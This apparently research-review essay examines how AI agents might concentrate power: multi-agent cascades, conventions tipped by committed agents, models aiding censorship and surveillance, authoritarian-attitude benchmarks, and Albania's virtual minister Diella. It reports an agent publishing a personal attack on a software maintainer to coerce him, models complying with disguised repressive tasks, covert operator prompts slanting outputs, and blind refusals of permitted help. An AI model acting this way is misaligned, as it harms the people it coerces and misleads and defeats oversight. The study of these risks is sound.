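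No single discussion dominated the large groups, though. In the trend Venkatesh and Cui fitted, the largest cascade grew only about 34-fold when the number of agents rose 64-fold, from 8 to 512. If total activity grew in proportion to the number of agents, the largest cascade's share of it fell by almost half.

### Forcing agents to combine their work

Large groups were better at starting discussions than at finishing them. In a typical cascade, 30% of events were delegations, 21% were contradictions and 19% were merges. In the largest 1% of cascades, delegations rose to 45% and contradictions to 34%, while merges fell to 8%. Of the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed.

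Venkatesh and Cui therefore designed an intervention called Deficit-Triggered Integration. A program counts the events in each cascade, estimates how much unresolved disagreement a cascade of that length should have, and subtracts the number of merges. If the result exceeds a threshold taken from earlier runs, the program collects the latest claim from every active branch, has a model combine them into one, and sends the combined claim to the agents as their new shared starting point.

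The intervention improved task success by 2% to 12% relative to the original rate, with the largest gains on planning tasks in densely connected groups. Since GPT-4o-mini groups solved about 45% of planning tasks overall, a 12% relative gain means five or six more solved tasks per hundred. The busiest agents' share of the work also fell, though Venkatesh and Cui show this only in a graph.

They take the improvement as proof that the lack of merging caused the failures. That seems plausible, but the intervention also adds an extra model call at a difficult moment, and the additional reasoning might have helped even without a merge. A better control would give the agents an extra call to continue their separate lines of argument.

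Power can stay concentrated even when the work is spread more evenly. The merging prompt is an instruction to resolve the remaining disagreements in a single claim, which everyone then builds on. In the benefits agency, whoever writes that prompt could influence which of the auditors' objections are kept, even if every auditor wrote the same number of claims. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping the original claims available and listing unresolved objections beside the merged claim.

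### Are the busiest agents an elite?

Venkatesh and Cui measure how much agents write, but "elite" usually suggests people who have power over others and are hard to displace. The case officers in the benefits agency might write nine-tenths of its documents while the director makes every important decision. Unlike an elected manager in the Hierarchical Game, an agent that writes a lot can't punish or reward anyone.

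An agent can also attract attention without winning the argument. Contradictions count as attention, so a bad claim that 30 agents contradict would look very influential. In the unsuccessful high-intensity runs, contradictions made up a larger share of the busiest agents' activity, and merges a smaller share, than in the successful ones, so some of the supposed elite may have been stuck in disputes. A more direct way to measure influence would be to trace each final answer back to the claims it relied on, then check how often an agent's claims prevailed when others disagreed.

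The agents all used the same model, so greater ability is unlikely to explain why the busiest ones led. They probably differed in their position in the network, their task and what happened early in the run. In a star network, the software gives one agent a privileged position before any work begins.

Most importantly, the study can't test for elite closure, because no agent remembers anything from one run to the next. An agent that dominated one discussion starts the next task with no reputation or following. Work can be divided very unequally within every task and still even out over a year if different agents lead each time.

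Researchers could test for closure by giving a group of 20 agents a lasting memory and many different tasks. If the two busiest agents on each task were a random pair, at least one of them would be among the two busiest on the next task about 19% of the time. A much higher rate would show that the same agents tend to stay busiest. The researchers would then need to move agents between positions in the network, because if an agent leads only while it is at the centre, its lead comes from the designer's choice of layout.

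Researchers could also attach the same claim to a well-known agent in some runs and to a newcomer in others. If the group ignored the claim only when it came from the newcomer, newcomers would face a barrier unrelated to the quality of their work. Another test would be to make the leading agents start giving bad answers and measure how long the others kept following them.

The study also doesn't compare the agents with human teams, whose contributions can be uneven too. Venkatesh and Cui cite Wikipedia, where a small fraction of participants accounts for a disproportionate share of the activity.

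### How a convention arises without a centre

Agents can also shape what a whole group does without doing more than their share of the work. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five encounters in its prompt but isn't told that it belongs to a group.

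With all four models, groups nonetheless settled on shared conventions. An agent that matched its partner almost always repeated its letter, and one that failed to match usually switched. At first many letters circulated, but once one was slightly more common, agents that used it succeeded more often and kept using it, so it spread to everyone. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, without a leader or a reward for agreeing as a group.

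Groups of agents can consistently favor one option even when the agents individually show no preference, which Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. They tested for this by reducing the choice to two equally useful letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents with no history chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference, but all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

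The preference for M appeared as agents built up a history. After one failure, their choices still balanced out overall. But an agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M about 56% of the time on average across the likely histories. M therefore produced more matches, which led more agents to use it.

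So the bias lies partly in the individual agents. A tester could detect it in a single agent by giving it the right histories, but would miss it if the agent's memory were empty. If the benefits agency tested each new case-officer agent only on its first case, it could overlook a shared habit that later determined how the whole office handled ambiguous applications.

The evidence for collective bias is very strong for some models and weak for others. Llama 3 groups also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 groups favoured one letter in 36 of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups split 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely to win.

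In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may know such games from their training data and reproduce the expected result. They also argue that agreement is almost automatic if agents keep using whichever word last matched. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that agents that rigidly kept their first successful word would get stuck with different words in different pairs. They also asked the models about the prompt, and every model took it to describe two players, not a population.

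The reply makes it unlikely that the models were following a remembered script, but training may still have shaped their habits. The origin of those habits may matter little to an institution, because a hundred agents converging on a bad practice is a problem whatever the cause. If the cause is their training, the supplier is best placed to correct them.

### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

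Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always used the other one. The rest of the group could still adapt. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest of the group, using figures from the supplement to the 2024 preprint of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. The stronger convention is the letter that groups tended to choose when they started without any history.

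| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the stronger convention | Needed to overturn the weaker convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Claude's threshold was close to that, while Llama 2 needed a majority to overturn its stronger convention. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. The comparison between models isn't exact, because the Llama 3 groups were larger, their agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and each test was run three times instead of ten.

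The program chooses partners at random, so five committed agents in a group of 24 do only about a fifth of the talking, but they determine what everyone ends up using. Measuring how much each agent contributes would not reveal this influence.

Low thresholds make it easier for committed agents to change a convention, for better or worse depending on what those agents promote. A director could place five agents in an office of 24 and have them always treat a missing signature as grounds for refusal. If the others adapted to them as the Claude agents did, refusal would become normal practice without an order that a court could examine. But five auditing agents that always asked the claimant for the signature could end that practice, even if the director wanted to keep it.

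These effects don't cancel out when one convention is stronger than the other. A single Llama 3 agent could move its group from Q to M, but moving the group back took six. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences in four other models, using equations that predict how large populations behave. In one case with a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could replace one word with another if they were committed to the change, while the reverse change required more than 63%. Another word fell out of use without any committed agents, and no number of them could restore it.

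A convention that nobody can reverse resembles elite closure, but it may have no elite behind it. It concentrates power only if it also gives fewer people or agents control over decisions or resources, as might happen if agents got used to sending every difficult case to the same office. If all the agents use the same model, its supplier may also be able to change a convention by updating the model, without relying on a minority of agents.

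The thresholds are hard to apply to a real agency. Flint and colleagues found that they depend on group size, at least until the group is fairly large, and that a group can sometimes reach a new convention through an intermediate one even when a direct change would be much harder. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that in simpler simulated populations the threshold also depends on who meets whom. Real agents rarely meet at random, and five committed agents that everyone must consult could have more effect than five in a remote office.

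The letters also had no meaning, so agents lost nothing by switching. A case-officer agent clearly instructed to ask for missing signatures would have a reason to resist a colleague that refused claims without them. Ashery and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with conventions that matter and with groups that mix several models. A mixed group might be harder to capture if its models had different habits, though it could be harder to bring back to a good practice.

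An agency with complete logs could look for committed agents by checking which ones never change their answers after a disagreement. This would find the agents the director had planted, but also any auditor that kept reporting the same real error.

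## Censorship and control of information: model audits and opinion simulations

Censorship needs an authority to block messages, while a convention can spread through an office without any being blocked. As with the benefits agency's error rate, the people in charge could order agents to censor, the supplier could build the restriction into the model, or an agent with authority over others could impose it without being told to.

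Researchers have shown that models will often help with censorship and surveillance when asked, and that some models refuse political requests in patterns that resemble state censorship. But there is almost no direct evidence of AI agents in positions of authority silencing others on their own initiative.

### Censorship on request

The argument about obedient bureaucracies assumes that agents will follow orders human officials would refuse. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested part of this assumption on five leading models. Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a mass surveillance system or tracking down a company's critics. The requests had six levels of difficulty, from open to heavily disguised, and language models scored how much each response resisted.

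Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when the request looked like routine maintenance on software with an obviously repressive purpose, all five models complied almost every time. In one case, GPT-5.4 made a technical improvement to a system that flagged criticism of government officials. An agent in the benefits agency might likewise refuse to hide the error rate, yet update the program that deletes it.

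Hall concludes that models can't yet evaluate the systems they contribute to. That may not fully explain why they comply, because Opus 4.6 once warned of a significant concern and then did the work anyway. Asking each model separately what the software was for would show how often it recognised the purpose and went ahead. Hall also hadn't yet checked the scores against human raters, and he didn't give the same tasks to people, who might also ask few questions if hired to fix one bug.

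In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested only surveillance requests and read every response by hand. Between March and May 2026, ChatGPT, accessed through its public website, gave substantive help on 33 of 55 plainly worded requests (60%). Its answers rarely mentioned usage policies or suggested alternatives that would protect privacy, and some responses that began as refusals went on to give instructions. The set of requests was not designed to be representative, so the 60% rate does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The set also includes tasks with ordinary uses, such as facial recognition across several cameras.

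There is also some evidence of real use. Hussain cites an OpenAI report on accounts, apparently from China, that the company banned in February 2025. Their operators had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool meant to identify human rights demonstrations and pass the findings to the Chinese authorities. ChatGPT helped them build the tool but didn't run the surveillance as an agent.

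Training can reduce compliance. According to a June 2026 update in Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 does better on it than earlier versions. But a model trained on a test may score better partly because the test is familiar, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers can't see in advance. He also says that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards.

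People also disagree about whether models should refuse requests that could aid censorship. If an official asks for help to "streamline content moderation workflows", the request could describe ordinary administration or a system for suppressing critics, and the model often can't tell which. A model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless to most institutions, and it would let a private company overrule an elected government. Hall takes this objection seriously but replies that models should at least be able to see what they are helping to build. That seems right, and it suggests a middle course in which an agent reports its concern to an auditor outside the director's control, who would need to be free to act on the report.

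### How real systems came to serve authoritarian ends

Repressive uses of AI don't depend on language models. *From Democracies to Autocracies* traced six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to their current state. Each system had to use machine learning or another advanced statistical method, be used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and have enough public documentation in English. The researchers also wanted the systems to come from a range of political regimes.

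They chose Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, and SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam. The other three were Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza; the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang; and Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces.

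Authorities often reused data that people had supplied for another purpose. Moscow introduced Sfera to speed up payments, but by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some residents who had protested before reported arrests ahead of public holidays, before any protest had begun. Such a system can discourage dissent even if it doesn't delete messages.

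Safeguards often did little in practice. The Israeli military says that analysts verify Lavender's targets, but according to investigative reports, they spent 20 seconds checking whether a target was male. Police must log a reason for searching Flock's data, but many enter reasons too vague to audit. Russian law restricts the use of biometric data but exempts intelligence and law enforcement. The study also found systems that sorted people by group. Cameras in Xinjiang fed algorithms designed to detect Uyghurs, and SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others.

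Flock's camera network was no easier to keep in check than a centralised system, even though centralised systems face fewer vetoes. Its cameras belong to many businesses, neighbourhoods and police forces, so it was hard to tell who was responsible for misuse, and no single body could shut the network down. Dividing control among many users therefore protects people only if someone can still hold each user to account.

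These features appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. The study doesn't show how common they are, because it selected controversial systems and left the features that limit harm for later research. Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck hints at what those limiting features might be. The city published its pilot results, let outsiders evaluate the system and abandoned it after audits found bias. Outsiders also evaluated the British police vans, yet use of the vans is expanding, so an audit alone may not be enough to limit harm.

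### Limits that suppliers build in

A model can restrict what people learn even if nobody in the institution wants it to. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared models from China and elsewhere and found that the Chinese models refused political questions substantially more often. A higher refusal rate could mean that a model is cautious about everything, so one also needs to know which requests it refuses.

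Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models by changing one feature of a request at a time. They set the same political task in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution wouldn't explain this difference, because only the name of the place had changed.

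Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it favoured the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship found that officials tolerate much harsh criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. The models similarly refused more often when a request involved mobilising people, even for a peaceful pro-government event.

The copy wasn't exact, because the models also refused some criticism that involved no organising, even though they could tell criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer has reason to block too much, because the authorities may punish it for material it lets through. Tolerating complaints helps a government learn things such as which local officials are corrupt, but the developer doesn't get this benefit.

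This doesn't establish that Chinese law caused the refusals, since models from different countries also differ in their training data and design. The location of a restriction also matters, because a filter on the supplier's own service no longer applies when someone runs the model elsewhere, while a restriction in the model's parameters remains in every copy. Liu and colleagues found the difference between China and other settings even among open-weight models, which suggests that some restrictions could remain when a model is copied, but their experiments can't separate the effects of filters from those of the parameters.

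*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics, almost all in Chinese, asking it to comment on each as a social issue in China. In some cases the service openly blocked the request, returning an error message about risky content instead of an answer. Other restrictions are harder to notice. When Liu and colleagues wrote to the models in Chinese, the models more often deflected the question instead of openly refusing it, so a count of refusals alone would miss this. Outsiders also can't track what a model withholds the way they can find and count deleted posts, because only the person who asked sees the response.

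Such patterns also appear in non-Chinese models and outside China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested ten commercial models by asking them for material critical of governments and leaders. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, sent its requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States. The models refused 34% of requests about places with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about places with permissive laws.

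The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* calls this possible "censorship-by-proxy", because people abroad could lose help with speech that their own laws permit. It compared five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities with five that have no such laws or don't enforce them. The two groups surely differ in other ways, including how much the models' training data says about their leaders. Repeating the requests with invented leaders and varying only the speech laws would help isolate the cause.

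Safety training can also protect an authority without mentioning politics. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help users get around rules, even when the rules are absurd, deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. An auditor in the benefits agency who asked an agent for a way around a ban on publishing the error rate might get no help. A Philosophy of Computing post about the same research, also titled *Blind Refusal*, pairs this with Hall's finding. A censor would benefit if agents helped to build its tools, and would benefit further if they then refused to help people evade them.

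Such refusals have some justification, because a user can easily claim that a rule is unjust, and the model usually can't check. But an agent could explain how to appeal against a rule without helping anyone break it.

### Agents that censor on their own

To show that agents censor unprompted, an experiment would have to give an agent the authority to block messages, let it decide whether to use that authority, and record what it blocks. *Democracy-in-Silico* comes close. Agents in its simulated legislature proposed suppressing the opposition, but their personas had predisposed them to do so.

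The nearest real case involved an agent with no authority. Anthropic (2026) recounts how an autonomous agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, after he rejected its contribution, to pressure him into reversing the decision. This attempted coercion is worrying for other reasons, but the maintainer held the authority, so he could still refuse, and the agent couldn't delete his reply.

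Researchers could easily test directly whether a supervising agent censors criticism of itself. They could put the agent in charge of all messages between auditors and press staff, with no instruction about criticism, and have the auditors submit pairs of equally accurate reports, one embarrassing to the supervisor and one about something else. If the supervisor blocked 30% of the embarrassing reports and 5% of the others, it would be protecting itself. Repeating the test with a goal such as "maintain public confidence" would show how much an innocent instruction can increase censorship. If an agent censored reports only after such an instruction, whoever wrote the instruction would be partly responsible.

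### Authoritarian attitudes and what models do with them

Without direct tests of this kind, researchers might look for authoritarian attitudes in models. In an early attempt, *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs* (Jin, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) asked LLMs to name role models. Up to half of the political figures the LLMs named were authoritarian. But a model that names a dictator may only be repeating an association from its training data, so we can't infer from its answer how it would treat a critic.

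*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, June 2026), a benchmark, tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States. It measured three parts of authoritarianism: support for harming people when an authority approves it (aggression), obedience to authority (submission), and strong attachment to traditional norms (conventionalism).

The models took three kinds of test. The first used 15 questionnaires that social scientists had developed for people. One statement was that the country needs law and order more than civil rights. Models either picked a level of agreement or answered in their own words, and three judge models rated the written answers. The second test put models in 120 short scenarios and offered five ways to act. The third gave them 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics, and a judge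 model checked whether the text endorsed authoritarian views without enough criticism.

The table shows how often models gave authoritarian answers to the questionnaires in their own words. It lists the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring models from each region.

| Region | Lowest rate (95% interval) | Highest rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek V3.2, 16.7% (7.4–35.7) | Qwen3 30B, 40.0% (25.7–79.5) |
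| European Union | Mistral Large, 20.0% (8.5–42.2) | EuroLLM 9B, 52.1% (33.0–100) |
| Russia | YandexGPT 5 Lite, 15.1% (3.9–33.6) | GigaChat 20B, 79.0% (51.6–100) |
| United States | Claude Haiku 4.5, 21.4% (11.0–42.4) | Grok 4.1 Fast, 52.4% (34.4–100) |

The differences within regions are larger than any obvious difference between them, and Einwiller and colleagues conclude that a model's origin doesn't predict its score. But they tested only two models each from China and the EU, and used prompts only in English, so they could easily have missed a moderate regional difference. Jin and colleagues found more authoritarian answers when they asked in Mandarin.

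The intervals are so wide partly because the judges missed most authoritarian answers. They caught 38% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. Einwiller and colleagues correct for this with

true rate = (flagged rate − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03).

If the judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.35, or 20%. By the same formula, GigaChat's corrected rate of 79% implies that the judges flagged about 31% of its answers. Each additional percentage point in the flagged rate adds almost three points to the corrected rate, so small errors in the flagged rate also almost triple.

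The rates were far lower on the realistic tasks, at no more than 7.7% for any finished model. This may be because ordinary writing tasks offer fewer openings for authoritarian views, though selecting riskier tasks didn't consistently raise the rates. Developers may also train models to avoid such views in realistic settings. Einwiller and colleagues examined this possibility with Olmo 3, whose developer has released versions from several stages of training. The version from before this training already had a low rate, so the training can't explain much of the gap, at least for Olmo.

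The questionnaires may also measure something different in language models than in people. People's answers to related items tend to correlate, but the models' answers did so on only some questionnaires. When models had to choose from fixed options, their scores had almost no correlation with their behaviour on realistic tasks (0.01). The correlation was 0.65 when they answered in their own words, though the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91. The percentages from the questionnaires and the writing tasks also aren't directly comparable, because the questionnaires used loaded statements, while the writing tasks were neutral and models could avoid the subject.

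Models sometimes act worse than their stated views suggest. They rarely endorsed aggression in their own words but often chose it in the vignettes, and the kings in Borah's simulation governed worse than their test answers suggested. None of AuAu's tests gives a model real authority over anyone, so a low score on writing tasks is weak evidence that an agent would leave its critics alone.

Einwiller and colleagues then used a system prompt, an instruction that an AI system's operator sets and users normally don't see, to tell the models to promote authoritarian views secretly. The tendency rose in 15 of the 17 models, and the increase was very large on the realistic tasks. Four of the 17 are versions of one Olmo model at different stages of training. Counting them as one model is fairer and gives 12 of 14, nearly the same proportion.

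Claude Haiku 4.5 refused outright, and its score fell slightly. YandexGPT's behavior didn't change, and Einwiller and colleagues can't explain why. If YandexGPT responds only weakly to operators' instructions, it might also fail to follow an instruction to be fair.

The operator's instructions matter more than the model's default attitudes. A benefits agency could test a model, find nothing wrong and still give claimants slanted advice because the director added one paragraph to the model's instructions. To catch this, auditors would have to read the instructions in use and test the complete system without warning the agency.

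### How a shared adviser could lock in beliefs

People's access to information can also narrow without a censor. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a language model learns people's opinions from its training data and repeats them to its users. The users become more confident in those opinions, and their later messages help train the next version. Eventually a belief may become so dominant that contrary evidence hardly affects it.

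The loop works by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose 100 case officers estimate how many claims are fraudulent, and all consult the same adviser agent. The true rate is 2%, but the first few cases happen to suggest 4%. The officers report this to the adviser, which combines their estimates and sends the result back. Each officer takes the adviser's figure as independent confirmation, although it includes the officer's own estimate. The officers then report the same figure with more confidence, and the adviser counts it again.

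In the formal model, λ₁ is the weight that the adviser gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives the adviser's. With N − 1 people and one adviser, the group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is how much recycled confidence returns to the adviser after one unit goes round the loop. If both weights are 0.2, each of the 100 officers takes on 0.2 units from the adviser, and the adviser gets back 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 units. The recycled evidence quadruples on every trip and soon overwhelms anything the officers learn from new cases. If both weights are 0.05, only a quarter of a unit comes back, and new evidence eventually corrects the mistake.

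Large groups therefore need very little trust to get stuck, but only if the adviser treats 100 reports as 100 separate pieces of evidence. If it counted their average as one report, λ₁ would shrink as the group grew, and group size would make no difference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group. They also mention forces outside the model that counter lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

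Using several advisers may also help. Dividing the officers among ten separate advisers, with weights of 0.2, would cut the result from 4 to 0.4. The benefit would disappear if people placed much greater trust in a more personal adviser, and Qiu and colleagues warn that personalised models could just create smaller echo chambers.

To see how this might look in ordinary language, the researchers simulated 100 agents that consulted one authority, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read every agent's opinion and issued a summary. The agents believed the authority was an expert and revised their opinions according to their assigned level of trust. Another model rated each opinion from 0 to 1.

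Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the agents started in two opposing camps, with an average opinion near 0.5, and ended close together at about 0.9.

Surprisingly, summarizing everyone's views led to an extreme. The model may have had a leaning of its own, which grew through repetition as the preference for the letter M did in the naming game. Every agent and the authority ran on the same model, so the simulation can't separate that leaning from the effect of the loop, though running it again without the authority would help. The simulation shows that the agents' views converged, but not that they settled on something false, because the topics were matters of opinion and no new evidence arrived.

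Qiu and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the simulation, using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over a year. They identified the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, concentrating on those about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should decline, and the trend should turn downward when a new model version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

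Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. However, the trend turned downward at all three version changes with available data. The study then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change hadn't come from different people joining. All six measures pointed to a decline, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

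A new version might also change what people ask about, which could reduce variety without changing anyone's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. An AI company could find out more by randomly giving some users an updated model and others the old one, then asking both groups about their beliefs months later.

A locked-in belief, like an entrenched convention, may serve nobody, but it could also help whoever controls the adviser. For example, a director who secretly adjusted the first few summaries might later see 100 officers report her preferred figure as their own conclusion.

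### Whether floods of posts favour established voices

Agents can also make people harder to hear by posting too much. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, consider groups of agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate and adapt to how people respond. Once such accounts fill a platform, readers and ranking algorithms can't easily tell which posts come from people. They may rely instead on signs of status, such as fame, follower counts and verification badges. Attention then moves to celebrities, politicians and large brands, and ordinary users lose their audience.

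Suppose 900 of every 1,000 posts come from ordinary people and 100 from famous accounts. If agents add another 9,000, the chance that a randomly chosen post comes from an ordinary person falls from 90% to 9%. Showing only famous accounts would remove the agents' posts, but also all 900 posts from ordinary people. Critics without a following would have trouble being noticed, though this isn't censorship, because nobody has ordered anyone to be silent.

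Swarms of artificial accounts could also drive particular critics out of public life. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of these accounts harassing a journalist or whistleblower and adapting as the target responds. The target may withdraw before anyone discovers that the accounts are fake.

These claims are conditional, and past campaigns are a reason to treat them with caution. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Agents could produce more convincing material at a larger scale, but they would still have to reach people who weren't already receptive.

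A return to established outlets could help readers avoid fabrication, because professional journalists can identify their sources and answer for mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether these outlets are plural, transparent and open to different people. Ten independent newspapers that investigate readers' complaints could give a badly treated claimant a larger audience than a crowded platform did, but a single owner of all ten could keep the complaint out of every one.

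Platforms could also offer ordinary users an easy way to prove that they are human, one that doesn't depend on being famous. To find out whether agents were making it harder for people to be heard, researchers could follow new accounts that belong to real people and compare how many readers they reach before and after agents flood a platform. A rise in famous accounts' share of attention wouldn't be enough evidence on its own, since those accounts might be posting more.

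## Public bodies, markets and online communities that already use agents

Governments have so far given agents much less authority than the publicity suggests. Vedanta and Kumaraguru, whose simulated ministries often abused their offices, note that few real agents hold formal authority and that governments use AI mainly for narrow tasks in procurement, compliance and administration. Real cases still show who can overrule a system when its output affects actual people. They also show that it can be hard to tell whether an agent has shifted power, because a government may reorganise an office while automating it.

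### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. According to its official government profile, it had registered 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents from the site carried its digital seal. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister who would make public tenders, the competitions for government contracts, "100% incorruptible".

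The presidential decrees that appointed the cabinet didn't list Diella as a member, and they made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella decided anything, and reported that the government had published no details about its training data, code or human supervision. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* also concluded that Diella was not really part of the government. It lists Rama among people who claimed that AI could improve on politicians, starting with the backers of a 2017 petition to put a Russian voice assistant on the presidential ballot.

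Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor the law provides for. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The court found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and not a minister. It also held that public powers belong to the bodies and officials the law assigns them to, so a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

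Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists conditions the court added for using AI in public administration. The use must have a clear legal basis and human oversight, and institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. The official who holds the legal power stays responsible and can't blame the technology.

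These are sensible limits, but the court set them out while declining to decide the case. It held that it couldn't review the decrees as a law because they addressed one person rather than setting general rules. It also held that a fifth of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the ruling therefore doesn't confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. Another agreed with the outcome but warned that the court had ruled on questions nobody had raised, which could make it harder to bring them later.

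According to the decision, as quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the rules on eligibility and incompatible functions don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person. Those rules help keep ministers' private interests out of their decisions. If Diella ever influences tenders, similar rules would have to apply to the people who build and run it. 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. The investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, and the suspect tenders don't include Diella's own development, but the case shows why a bidder might want to know who can edit the software.

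Diella currently has no authority. The decrees suggest that if it gained some, Rama could change the system or switch it off, whereas a human minister who disagreed with him could at least resign in public.

### Decisions that moved before the AI arrived

Albania is concentrating procurement decisions in fewer public bodies, but Diella isn't the cause. In Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama says that a specialised state body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, has taken over tenders from ministries and is gradually taking over those of the main agencies, while local authorities can choose whether to use it.

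At the time, the AI procurement system was still a plan. Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had reviewed them without objection, and construction was about to begin. In NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026), Rama says he wants the reform finished in 2027. The government's Media and Information Agency reports that the purchasing operator will get six months of technical support from UNOPS, the United Nations' project services office.

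In November 2026 the government presented its new centralised procurement model. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on every business so that firms don't have to collect paperwork for each bid. This should save time, but a mistake in a firm's central file could harm all its bids rather than just one, so firms will need a quick way to see and correct the file.

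Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, which will handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he says that losing bidders will be able to check every page and that the process will be "manually auditable". That access could matter more than the software. If losing bidders can also appeal to someone outside the operator, one central body might be easier to challenge than a dozen ministries were. Without such an appeal, a bidder could find that it lost unfairly but have no way to contest the decision.

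The AI isn't running yet, so nobody can have measured its effect. Telegrafi's *Rama* offers a possible baseline. In it, Rama reports an average of 3.7 bidders per tender in Albania and 3.2 in the EU. Single-bidder contracts are harder to compare because he says they make up 23.3% of Albanian contracts (32.3% in the EU), but also that only 12% of procurements completed in 2025 had one bidder (14% in the EU). These percentages must count different things, and an outside body would have to settle on one definition before the system starts.

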